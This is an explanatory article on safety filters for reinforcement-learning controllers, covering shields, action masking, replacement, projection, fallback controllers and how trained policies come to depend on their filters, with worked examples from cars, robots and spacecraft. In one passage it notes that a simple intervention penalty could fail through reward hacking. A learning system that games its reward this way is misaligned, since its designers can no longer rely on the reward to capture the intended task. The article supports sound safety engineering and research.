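Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. An engineer writes a rule that leaves the learned controller alone until the obstacle is 5 metres away and then brakes fully. The car hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 5) = √50, or about 7 m/s. The rule works as written and starts braking before the car hits anything, but by then no action can prevent the crash.

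In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The system must slow the car long before the edge, because it has to avoid every state from which the fall is unavoidable.

A better rule keeps the car in states from which it can still stop. If d is the distance to the obstacle, these are the states where d ≥ v²/10. The rule must also check the state each action leads to, because the car cannot react until its next decision. Suppose it decides every 0.1 seconds and is now 11 metres from the obstacle.

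| Action for the next 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 9.99 m | 10.40 m | Blocked |
| Hold the speed | 10 m/s | 10.00 m | 10.00 m | Allowed |
| Brake fully | 9.5 m/s | 10.03 m | 9.03 m | Allowed |

If the car holds its speed, it will be 10 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and only full braking will pass the test at the next decision. Full braking will then keep passing the test until the car stops just short of the obstacle.

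### The safety check

The test in the table is an example of what Krasowski and colleagues call a safety function, φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a checking procedure has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

For a hard guarantee, φ(s, a) may equal 1 only if every state s′ that could follow meets two conditions:

1. s′ is within the safety limits.
2. At least one action a′ in s′ has φ(s′, a′) = 1.

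The guarantee follows by induction if the system starts in a state that has a verified action and the filter executes only verified actions. The next state is within the limits by condition 1 and has a verified action by condition 2, so the same argument applies to the state after that. Krasowski and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. Only the last state of an episode does not need a further safe action. The 5-metre rule fails condition 2 because a car 6 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s is within the limits but has no safe action left.

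Wind, slippery floors and measurement errors mean that one action can have many outcomes, so the check must cover every state that could follow. The procedure usually calculates a set that encloses all of these states and checks the whole set.

The definition of φ refers to itself, so engineers need a way to calculate it. One way is to find, in advance, a set of states such that from any state in the set, some action will keep the system in the set whatever disturbances occur. For the car, with no disturbances, that set is d ≥ v²/10, and the filter only has to check that the next state is inside it. The other way is to simulate the proposed action and a planned sequence of actions after it, and check that the system stays within the limits until it reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

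### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter can use the safety check in three ways. Suppose the delivery robot's policy assigns a probability of 50% to driving forward, 20% to turning left, 20% to turning right and 10% to waiting. A patient has stepped in front of the robot, so φ is 0 for driving forward and 1 for the other three actions.

Masking removes the unsafe action before the robot chooses and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

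π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) × π(a | s) / (sum of π over the safe actions)

The robot now turns left or right with probability 0.2/0.5 = 40% each and waits with probability 20%.

With replacement, the policy chooses an action first, and the filter substitutes a safe one if the choice is unsafe. If the substitute is always to wait, the robot waits 60% of the time. If the filter picks one of the three safe actions at random, the robot turns left about 37% of the time, turns right about 37% of the time, and waits about 27% of the time.

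Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s and the highest safe speed is 0.8 m/s, the filter sends 0.8 m/s to the motors. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for speeds but often meaningless for a list of separate options, since turning left is no closer to driving forward than waiting is.

| Method | What the filter needs | What reaches the system | Suitable actions |
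|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The set of safe actions, before the policy chooses | The policy's choice from that set | Discrete; continuous only in special cases |
| Replacement | The proposed action and at least one safe substitute | The proposed action if it is safe, otherwise the substitute | Discrete or continuous |
| Projection | The proposed action, a formula for the safe set and a measure of distance | The nearest safe action | Continuous |

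Masking a discrete list of actions is simple, but the filter has to check every action, so the work grows with the length of the list. A continuous range contains infinitely many actions, so the filter can't check each one. Krasowski and colleagues found no earlier masking method for continuous actions and proposed one that shrinks the policy's whole range onto the safe range. If a robot can steer between −30 and 30 degrees and the safe range is −10 to 10, the filter divides every steering angle by three, so a proposal of 9 degrees becomes 3 even though 9 was safe. The method also requires the two ranges to have the same centre, so if the real safe range were −10 to 25 degrees, the filter would still use −10 to 10.

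For projection, engineers commonly describe the safe set with a control barrier function. This function assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, such as d − v²/10 for the car. The filter limits how fast this number may fall, more strictly near the edge. When the system responds to actions in a simple enough way, a computer can quickly find the nearest safe action. Finding a suitable function is harder, especially when obstacles move.

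Another version of projection uses model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that starts with an action as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends in a state where the system can stay safe. It executes only the first action. If a search fails, it follows the rest of the last successful plan.

### Fallback controllers

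A fallback controller takes over when the learned controller is about to do something unsafe. It can be as simple as the remaining steps of an earlier plan. Engineers call the general arrangement the Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple, conservative one that engineers understand well, and a switch between them.

For the car, the fallback controller brakes fully, and the switch activates it whenever the learned controller's next action would leave too little distance to stop. Engineers have to prove that the fallback keeps the car safe from every state in some region, and that the switch acts before the car leaves that region. Neither proof depends on the neural network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proofs. The 5-metre rule is also a fallback with a switch, and it fails because its switch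 acts too late.

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar arrangement in industrial plants. An efficient controller runs until the system raises a warning, and then a conservative policy takes over until the system is far from its limits again. Waiting until then prevents rapid switching between the two, but the plant runs less efficiently while the conservative policy is in control.

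A fallback requires only one safe action per state, while masking requires the filter to find a large share of the safe actions. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a fallback is the only feasible option when the set of safe actions would take too long to calculate. The fallback action must be safe in every situation where the system might switch to it. For example, a car can stop, but a drone may have to land. A robot that stops in front of an emergency ward avoids a collision but may block a patient's bed, so its designers would also have to treat blocked doorways as unsafe states.

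### Shields: rules calculated from a model

An engineer can work out the rule for one car and one obstacle by hand. When several requirements interact, software can derive the rule. For example, an algorithm can calculate a filter, called a shield, from a formal specification of what must never happen and a model of how the system can behave.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each time the inlet valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The model specifies only that the inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed, and that the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per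 second. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the controller has to learn.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve can add up to 2 × 3 = 6 litres before it may close again if no water is drawn in the meantime. From 93 litres the tank can reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not. A closed valve can let the level fall by 3 litres before it may open, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The algorithm derived these two limits, which are not in the specification, by combining the requirements with the model. This gave a problem with 602 states, and the algorithm produced the shield in less than a second.

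The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, describes the steps for a drone flying between buildings in the wind:

1. Mark every collision state as dangerous.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the drone does, the wind could push it into a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

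The states that remain unmarked are those from which the drone can avoid a collision forever, whatever the wind does. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is an unmarked state. The unmarked states meet the two conditions on φ by construction. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which can be very large.

An engineer can place the shield before or after the policy. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, which amounts to masking. Some training algorithms have versions that accept such a list, but others can be hard to adapt. A post-posed shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a post-posed shield also works on a finished controller that was trained without one. The policy can supply a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes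 the first safe one, so that the substitute stays close to what the policy prefers. The two arrangements give the same safety guarantee but affect training differently.

In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation of that rule without changing the score. All four test settings were simulations, so the results show that the method works when the model fits the system.

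Some systems have no action that is safe against every possible event. A drone can't rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically, and a shield designed for the worst case might keep it on the ground. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the drone could still keep its collision risk over a fixed number of steps no higher than a threshold ε. The total risk over a mission can still exceed ε. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an action with a 10% risk, a threshold of 10% and a mission of four steps. The shield permits the action at every step, because the drone could always choose a harmless alternative afterwards. A controller that takes the risky action all four times has a 34% chance of an accident. A shield that counted the risks already taken would prevent this, but it is harder to calculate and would restrict the drone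 because of dangers it has already survived.

### A safety layer learned from data

A shield requires somebody to supply a model. Dalal and colleagues studied the case where engineers have records of how a plant behaved but no equations for it. Their 2018 method, a form of projection, learns the model from those records.

The method works with safety signals, which are measured quantities that have to stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. For each signal c, a small neural network learns how strongly the signal reacts to each part of the action in the current state s. The predicted next value is

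c(next) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

where a is the action and g(s) is the network's output, with one number for each part of the action. The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but for any given state it is a straight-line function of the action. This makes it possible to write the nearest safe action as a formula. If the policy proposes μ and the limit is C, then

λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − C) / (g · g))

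a = μ − λg

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and the policy controls how much to slow down a fan and a pump. Each unit of slowdown adds 2 degrees for the fan and 1 for the pump, so g = (2, 1). The policy proposes slowing both by 1 unit, which would raise the temperature to 27. Then λ = (3 + 24 − 25)/5 = 0.4, and the corrected action is (1, 1) − 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.2, 0.6), which gives a predicted temperature of 25. The correction is larger for the fan because slowing it raises the temperature more. If the policy had proposed 0.2 for each, the predicted temperature would have been 24.6, λ would have been 0, and the action would not have changed.

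The formula is valid only if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. With several limits, the method calculates λ for each and applies the largest correction. If the plant were also near a limit on electrical power, running the fan faster to keep the temperature within its limit could break the power limit, and the formula would not account for this. Dalal and colleagues considered the assumption reasonable for an object moving among walls, since usually only one wall is nearest, and they saw no problems near corners. A general solver could handle several limits at once but would need more computation at every step.

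They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In two of them, a ball had to follow a moving target, along a line or inside a cube, without leaving a bounded region. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. For each task, they collected 1,000 episodes of random actions to train the signal model. They then trained the controller 10 times from different random starting points, running a test episode after every training episode and recording whether it ended in a violation.

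For comparison, they trained the same algorithm with a penalty for coming too close to the boundary. They tried six margins, from 0.08 to 0.23, for a corridor 1 unit wide. Every margin led to a substantial number of violations. The best margin differed from task to task, and the number of violations showed no clear trend as the margin grew. With the safety layer, no violations occurred in any of the 10 runs of each task. The controllers also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target reliably.

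The result is weaker evidence against penalties than it appears, because Dalal and colleagues varied where the penalty applied but not its size. They set it at 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, to match the scale of the task reward. The penalties were therefore no larger than the reward for success, but a safe policy can require a penalty many times larger. The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 random episodes, some of which could end at a boundary. In a real plant, the data from those episodes would have to come safely from existing logs or a conservative fallback.

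The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it does not ensure that the next state will also have a safe action. Dalal and colleagues compensated by adding a buffer, so that the layer started correcting the ball 0.1 units before the boundary and the spaceship 0.05 units before the wall. This works as long as the buffer is longer than the stopping distance, so, like the 5-metre braking rule, it would fail at higher speeds. The method also has no bound on the error of its learned model, so Krasowski and colleagues list it among the methods with probabilistic guarantees. No violations occurred in the experiments, but this was not proved to hold in general.

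When Dalal and colleagues collected the data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the signal model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. They concluded that varied data matters more than low prediction error. A plausible reason is that the layer has to know what would happen if the action changed, and episodes with a constant action contain little information about that. A log from a plant whose operators always respond in the same way could have the same weakness.

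### How the three filters compare

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection in simulations of balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a small four-rotor drone hovering at a fixed point. The drone could move only in a vertical plane, and random disturbances within a known range pushed it. All the methods used the same set of safe states. The researchers combined them with five training algorithms and trained every combination 10 times.

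The unfiltered controllers broke the limits during training on both tasks. After training, the methods performed about equally well on the pendulum task. No controller broke the limits in the final test episodes, and almost all of them, filtered or not, earned an average reward between about −0.06 and −0.15. The methods differed more on the drone task. The table gives results from 30 test episodes after training for three of the algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and TD3, which also uses continuous actions. Rewards closer to zero are better.

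| | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate without a filter | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Violation rate with any filter | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward without a filter | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Reward: replacement by a random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Reward: replacement by a fallback controller | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Reward: projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
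| Reward: masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

A fourth algorithm, SAC, gave a similar picture to TD3. Its violation rate was 0.96 without a filter and 0.00 with replacement or projection.

The proof predicts the zeros in the second row, because the simulated disturbances stayed within the range assumed in the safety check. The experiment therefore tests whether the filters were programmed correctly, but not whether the assumptions would hold outdoors.

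A filter can raise or lower the reward. With the two continuous algorithms in the table, the unfiltered drones failed at the task, and every filter improved the reward considerably. With discrete PPO, the unfiltered controller learned to hover without violations in the test, and every filter reduced its reward, although replacement by a random safe action came close to the unfiltered result. No filter was best for every algorithm. On average over the five algorithms, replacement performed better during training than projection or masking.

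The filter also intervened less often with replacement than with projection. With SAC, it changed 5% of actions when it replaced unsafe actions with a random safe one and 52% when it projected them. With TD3, the figures were 12% and 26%. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection puts the system at the edge of what is allowed, which often leaves very few safe actions for the next step, and fewer still if the policy proposes several more unsafe actions in a row. At the edge, rounding errors can also make an action unsafe or prevent the computer from finding any solution, so a projection filter needs a fallback as well.

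They recommend replacement as the easiest method for continuous actions and masking for discrete ones. They advise against projection unless an engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller for the system. They acknowledge that two small stabilization tasks are a narrow basis for this advice. The best choice may differ for a robot in a crowded corridor. Their literature review also found few applications to complicated systems or in the real world.

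### What rules cost

A filter with a hard guarantee also blocks harmless actions that it cannot prove safe. In the tank example, opening the valve at 95 litres would usually cause no overflow, because somebody might be drawing water. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone that had a 5% chance of being displaced by wind in each cell of the map. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a risk of up to 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it earned more reward than with the strict shield or with none. They also permitted more violations during training than the strict shield. Krasowski and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, an overcautious filter leaves a vehicle able only to stand at the side of the road.

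Rules also take skilled work. Someone has to turn "don't hit anyone" into a formula, decide which parts of the system matter for it, and choose a verification method that can handle them. Krasowski and colleagues list this need for expertise among the obstacles to wider use. They also note that most research covers only simple requirements, such as staying stable or reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area. Real traffic rules are more complicated. For example, a car has to wait at a red light and move off promptly when it turns green, and a filter that only blocks movement cannot make the car move.

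The most demanding requirement is a complete model of the system. If the inlet of the water tank can deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the room, even though the shield works as designed. The shield offers no further protection when the system departs from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the guarantee covers only systems that fit the model.

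An engineer can make the model cover more conditions, but that makes the rule more cautious. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road, where its brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. Under the original rule, the car starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle and hits it at √(100 − 2 × 2.5 × 10), again about 7 m/s. If the engineer assumes 2.5 m/s² from the start, the car stops in time on a wet road but has to keep 20 metres clear at that speed in all weather. A sensor for wet roads would allow a shorter distance on dry days, but then the guarantee would depend on the sensor.

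Krasowski and colleagues point out that a safety check can be right only if the system measures its state to within a known error. If the delivery robot's scanner misses a glass door, the filter only checks that the robot can stop before the wall behind it, so the robot may hit the door.

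## What a policy learns when a filter corrects it

When the delivery robot proposes 1.5 m/s and its filter sends 0.8 m/s to the motors, the patients in the corridor are equally safe whether or not the robot has learned to slow down by itself. That learning matters when the filter is missing or wrong, for example if a hospital moves the controller to a cheaper robot without the sensor the filter needs, or to a building for which nobody has written the rules. The controller's behavior then depends on what the training algorithm learned each time the filter stepped in.

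### What a mask does to the learning signal

A policy with a list of separate actions usually gives each action a score. An action's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each action's score. After a choice that earned a reward, training raises the score of the chosen action and lowers the others. These changes are called the policy gradient. For a return of 1, the gradient is 1 − p for the chosen action and −p for each of the others, where p is that action's own probability.

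Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions. All four scores are 1, so each action has a probability of 25%. The policy picks the first action and earns 1, which gives the gradient

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

Now suppose that a mask blocks the third action, by replacing its score with a huge negative number before the calculation of the probabilities. The other three actions have a probability of one third each, and the same choice gives

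(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The third action's score does not change, so the policy learns nothing about it, good or bad.

Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. A mask either leaves a score as it is or replaces it with a constant, and the mathematics behind the training algorithm holds in both cases. But the proof covers only a policy that keeps its mask. If the algorithm adds the second gradient to the scores once, they become 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. With the mask off, the probabilities are then 44%, 16%, 23% and 16%. The blocked action is now more likely than two of the permitted ones, only because training lowered their scores and left its score unchanged. In a neural network the scores share parameters, so the blocked action's score can also change, but nothing steers it in the right direction.

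### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simplified strategy game where workers harvest resources and carry them to a base. The controller earns a reward of 1 for each harvest and 1 for each delivery. At every step it must pick the square on the map whose unit will act. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a random pick is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

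Some controllers trained with a mask over the invalid squares, and others trained without a mask but with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The mask-trained controllers then ran with the mask off. The table gives average returns over four training runs.

| Map | With the mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training | Invalid units chosen per episode, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
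| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the largest map the controller wasted about three quarters of them once its mask was removed. It still earned far more than any controller trained with penalties, and Huang and Ontañón conclude that mask-trained controllers remain useful "to some extent" without the mask. On the same map, controllers trained with penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 made no invalid choices but also harvested almost nothing.

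For safety, the last column matters more than the returns. These actions were only invalid under the game's rules, so the game discards them and the controller loses a turn. If they had been dangerous, like a robot stepping off a kerb, good returns would not have made up for them. The experiment also used only one game, and the mask applied only to the choice of units, so even the masked controller could still issue commands that did nothing.

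### How useful actions disappear without a mask

The penalties did badly partly because valid choices were rare on the larger maps. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, March 2026) identified another cause. Suppose the delivery robot has an action "enter the lift", which works only when the robot stands in front of an open lift. Early in training the robot tries this action in corridors, where it does nothing, so the algorithm lowers the action's score there. The network uses many of the same internal features to describe a corridor and a lift lobby, so the score also falls in the lobby. By the time the robot first reaches an open lift, it has almost stopped trying to enter one.

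Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect. Let s* be a state that the controller has not yet reached, where action a is valid, and let n be the number of actions. If all actions start out equally likely, then after T training steps

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

K is the sum of all the downward pushes so far. Each push is larger when the policy still tries the action often, when the action does much worse than the alternatives, and when the features of s* resemble those of the states already visited. With 43 actions, the action's probability starts at 2.3%. It is at most 0.12% when K reaches 3, and 0.006% when K reaches 6.

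The result requires that invalid actions do worse than the best valid action in every visited state, and that the new state's features overlap with those of the visited states. The proof also assumes fixed features and scores that depend on them linearly, which is not how a deep network trains. Invalid actions don't need a penalty, because wasting a step is enough, but a penalty widens the gap between invalid and valid actions and so should make the early updates larger. Many algorithms add a small bonus for varied choices, which keeps the probability above a minimum. But with a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, the minimum in the theorem is e^(−10,000), which is too small to offer any protection.

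The predicted decline occurred in experiments with deep networks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, a controller has to descend staircases to make progress. Without a mask, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. At 0.01%, a controller would stand on a staircase for 10,000 steps on average before descending. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 50% and 100%.

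The unmasked controllers eventually recovered. With the largest of three network designs, they ended with an average return of 43.9, against 45.6 for masked ones, so in that case the suppression mainly slowed training. Removing the mask did much more damage, dropping the masked controller's return from 45.6 to −0.9. The other two designs fell to the same level. Even in a simple corridor task that every method could solve, controllers trained with a mask fell from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3 without it. Zabounidis and colleagues found that masking leaves the network's features for valid and invalid states highly similar. Because the mask always makes the distinction, the network isn't trained to make it.

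Their remedy is to train the network, while the mask is still on, to predict which actions the mask marks as valid. After training, the predictions replace the mask. The return was 43.2 when training weighted each prediction error by its effect on the policy, and 21.2 with a standard method that ignores this effect. The weighted version also raised the return with the true mask, to 48.8. Their definition of an invalid action includes catastrophic ones, such as walking into lava, which makes the work more relevant to safety than the strategy game. However, a predicted mask can be wrong, and the game scores do not show how often an error would have let a catastrophic action through.

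### Four ways to record a correction

Filters that check an action after the policy has chosen it raise a different problem, because the policy proposes one action and the system carries out another. The training algorithm needs a record of what happened, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to write it. If the robot proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter sends 0.8 m/s and the step earns −1, the record can contain:

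- the proposal of 1.5 with the reward of −1;
- the proposal of 1.5 with the reward of −1 minus a penalty for the intervention;
- the executed speed of 0.8 with the reward of −1;
- two entries, one with the proposal and the penalty and one with the executed speed.

The first way can make the policy dependent on the filter. Every proposal above 0.8 has the same effect and earns the same reward as 0.8, so the algorithm has no evidence that 1.5 is any worse. The policy can settle on 1.5 and earn the full return as long as the filter is there.

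The third way seems more accurate, since it pairs the reward with the action that produced it. But on-policy algorithms, such as PPO, the standard algorithm from the earlier comparisons, assume that the current policy chose all the actions in their data. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC, can learn from actions that another controller chose.

### When a controller comes to depend on its filter

The broadest test of these arrangements is *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run time assurance is an engineering term for filters that monitor a running system. The researchers trained 880 controllers with PPO and SAC on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking one spacecraft with another in two and in three dimensions. They trained every combination ten times from different random starting points and tested each finished controller 100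 times, with the filter on and with it off.

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft has to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The table shows results for PPO in two dimensions, with a filter that hands control to a fallback controller whenever the spacecraft is about to leave a precomputed safe region.

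| Training arrangement | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 |

The researchers call a controller dependent if its return and success rate drop significantly without the filter. The controller in the third row looks independent by success rate alone, since it docks the spacecraft almost as often with the filter off. But without the filter, it breaks a limit about 155 times in a 230-step episode. The filter had kept it within the speed limit throughout training, so it learned to dock but did not learn from its reward to slow down.

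Recording the executed action (last row) worked very badly with PPO. Without the filter, episodes lasted 18 steps on average, with a violation on nearly every one of them. On the pendulum task, the same setup kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter on, and for an average of 65 with it off.

Controllers did not always become dependent on the filter. On the pendulum, PPO controllers with the first two ways of recording did equally well with and without it. In two-dimensional docking, with another filter design that simulates the fallback controller to decide when to step in, controllers trained without a penalty docked 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. The drop was smaller for controllers trained with a penalty, from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised controllers docked 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it. Results also varied between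 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so the researchers conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent.

Across all the experiments, they rate a penalty for violations without a filter as most effective, but they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions where training itself has to be safe. The table shows the filtered version ahead, which was often the case with PPO but not with SAC. The SAC evidence from the docking tasks is weak because the reward had been tuned for PPO. In the two-dimensional docking task with the filter from the table, no SAC arrangement docked in more than 6% of tests.

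The ranking also doesn't count violations during training, and a real spacecraft that learned the speed limit from penalties would break it many times while learning. Although 1.1 violations per episode is a great improvement on 132, it does not guarantee safety.

### Charging for each intervention

Krasowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their simulated drone. Averaged across five training algorithms, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. It even beat the average of the unfiltered controllers. Recording the executed action helped with projection but made replacement worse, most clearly with PPO. Replacement plausibly got worse because a random safe substitute can be far from anything the policy would have chosen. They left masking out of this comparison because a masked policy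 never proposes an unsafe action.

A penalty for interventions is easier to set than a penalty for collisions, because while the filter is on, a penalty of the wrong size slows the robot down instead of causing injuries. It can still distort the task. Suppose the filter makes the short route completely safe, so that the robot earns 90 there and 80 on the long route, but the filter steps in five times per trip on the short route. With a penalty above 2 per intervention, the robot switches to the long route, even though the short one is now safe. This is sensible if the engineer expects to remove the filter, but otherwise the robot loses 10 points of reward per trip with no gain in safety.

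A fixed penalty is the same for proposals of 0.9 and 1.5 m/s, so it gives the algorithm no information about which is closer to acceptable. With projection, the penalty can grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so training can move the policy toward acceptable actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a simple penalty might need careful tuning in other settings, or fail altogether through reward hacking.

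Sometimes the larger problem is that the filter slows learning. A filter that blocks the short route makes the robot less likely to complete its first delivery by chance. Potential-based shaping can offset the slowdown without changing which of the permitted policies is best, though the best filtered controller can still never earn more than the best unfiltered one, because a filter only removes behaviours. An engineer can derive the potential from the rules. If the robot may enter a ward only after a nurse has unlocked the door, the potential can be minus the number of stages left, such as calling the nurse, waiting for the door and entering.

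### Training the policy through a learned filter

It is hard to write a filter for a robot with dozens of joints. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for a humanoid robot with 29 joints that has to stay out of regions where people might stand. One network learns to predict the worst violation that will follow an action if the robot then does its best to avoid harm. A second network, the filter, learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted violation within the limit. If no action is predicted to be safe, the filter moves towards the least harmful one.

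The task policy trains with the filter switched on and receives only the task reward, with no penalty for violations or interventions. It therefore learns as if the filter were part of how the robot's body responds. Zhang and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, the best policy in this setup earns as much reward as the best safe policy. Their learned filter is not perfect, and they claim no formal guarantee.

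With the learned filter, the robot stayed out of the protected regions in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated walks and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered controller, which was safe in only 80% of walks. At one of its settings, a filter based on a simplified hand-written model was safe in 99.71% of walks with practically the same return, so the learned filter's advantage on this task was about ten walks in 4,096. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each episode, it was safe 85.5% of the time with the learned filter, against 84.5% with the best setting of the hand-written filter. Its return was also lower with the learned filter, because it had learned to fall away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance.

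In a separate test, a policy performed worse when it had not trained with the filter it would have in use. On a task where a simulated car drives in circles inside a boundary, the average return was 19.20 with filter training and 8.96 without it, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. The researchers used only three training runs, and results without filter training varied widely, but the difference is plausible. If a delivery robot learns to use a corridor that its filter later closes, it may keep driving to the entrance and stopping there. Training with the filter on gives it a reason to find another route. A new policy trained from scratch through the finished filter did about as well as the original (18.46, with no violations), so an engineer could reuse one filter for several controllers.

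The drawback is that the task policy gets no signal that its unsafe proposals are unsafe. As with the first way of recording, it should therefore be prone to depending on the filter, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it with the filter off. The filter also learns from unsafe experience in simulation, so the method does not make training safe in the way a hand-written filter can.

### Which arrangement suits which purpose

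If the filter will stay on whenever the controller is in use, the policy can depend on it and should train with the same filter. Krasowski and colleagues advise masking for discrete actions, and the strategy-game results support this. For continuous actions they advise replacement, and the evidence favours adding a small penalty for each intervention and, if the algorithm is on-policy, recording the action the policy proposed. The filter must be as reliable as the safety claim requires, because the policy alone may be no safer than an untrained one.

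If a policy may be used without its filter, it needs a training signal that discourages unsafe actions. In the docking experiments, a penalty provided that signal, with or without a filter during training, while a filter alone did not. For discrete actions, a learned predictor of valid actions recovered most of the performance that controllers lost without their mask. None of these methods gives more than a soft constraint once the filter is gone. An engineer who plans to remove a filter should therefore first run the controller without it in simulation and count the violations as well as the successes.

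When the controller has to learn on the real machine, a filter built from a reliable model has to be on from the first step, because the controller learns from penalties only after a violation. Penalizing interventions as well has little downside there, and it makes the controller less likely to fail badly if someone later switches the filter off. This reduction in bad failures was a tendency in small simulated tasks, and it varied with the filter design and even the random starting point.

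## Why guarantees weaken in complex settings

Better rewards and better data make violations rarer, but only a verified filter can rule them out, and only while its assumptions are true. For a water tank, an engineer can check the assumptions by measuring the inlet and the outlet. On a city street, nobody can check them all. A hard guarantee needs five things:

- Engineers have written down every hazard that matters, in a form that software can check.
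- The model covers everything the real system can do.
- The system knows its own state to within a stated error.
- Every state the system can reach has at least one safe action.
- Other people stay within the limits that the engineers assumed.

Each of these becomes harder to meet as the setting grows.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Suppose the delivery robot's filter keeps it half a metre from people and walls. If the robot drives over an oxygen hose on the floor, it has broken no rule, and the proof is still valid. The engineers could add hoses to the list, then fire doors and wet floors, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

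Even familiar hazards are hard to write down. Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that road safety also includes following many traffic rules.

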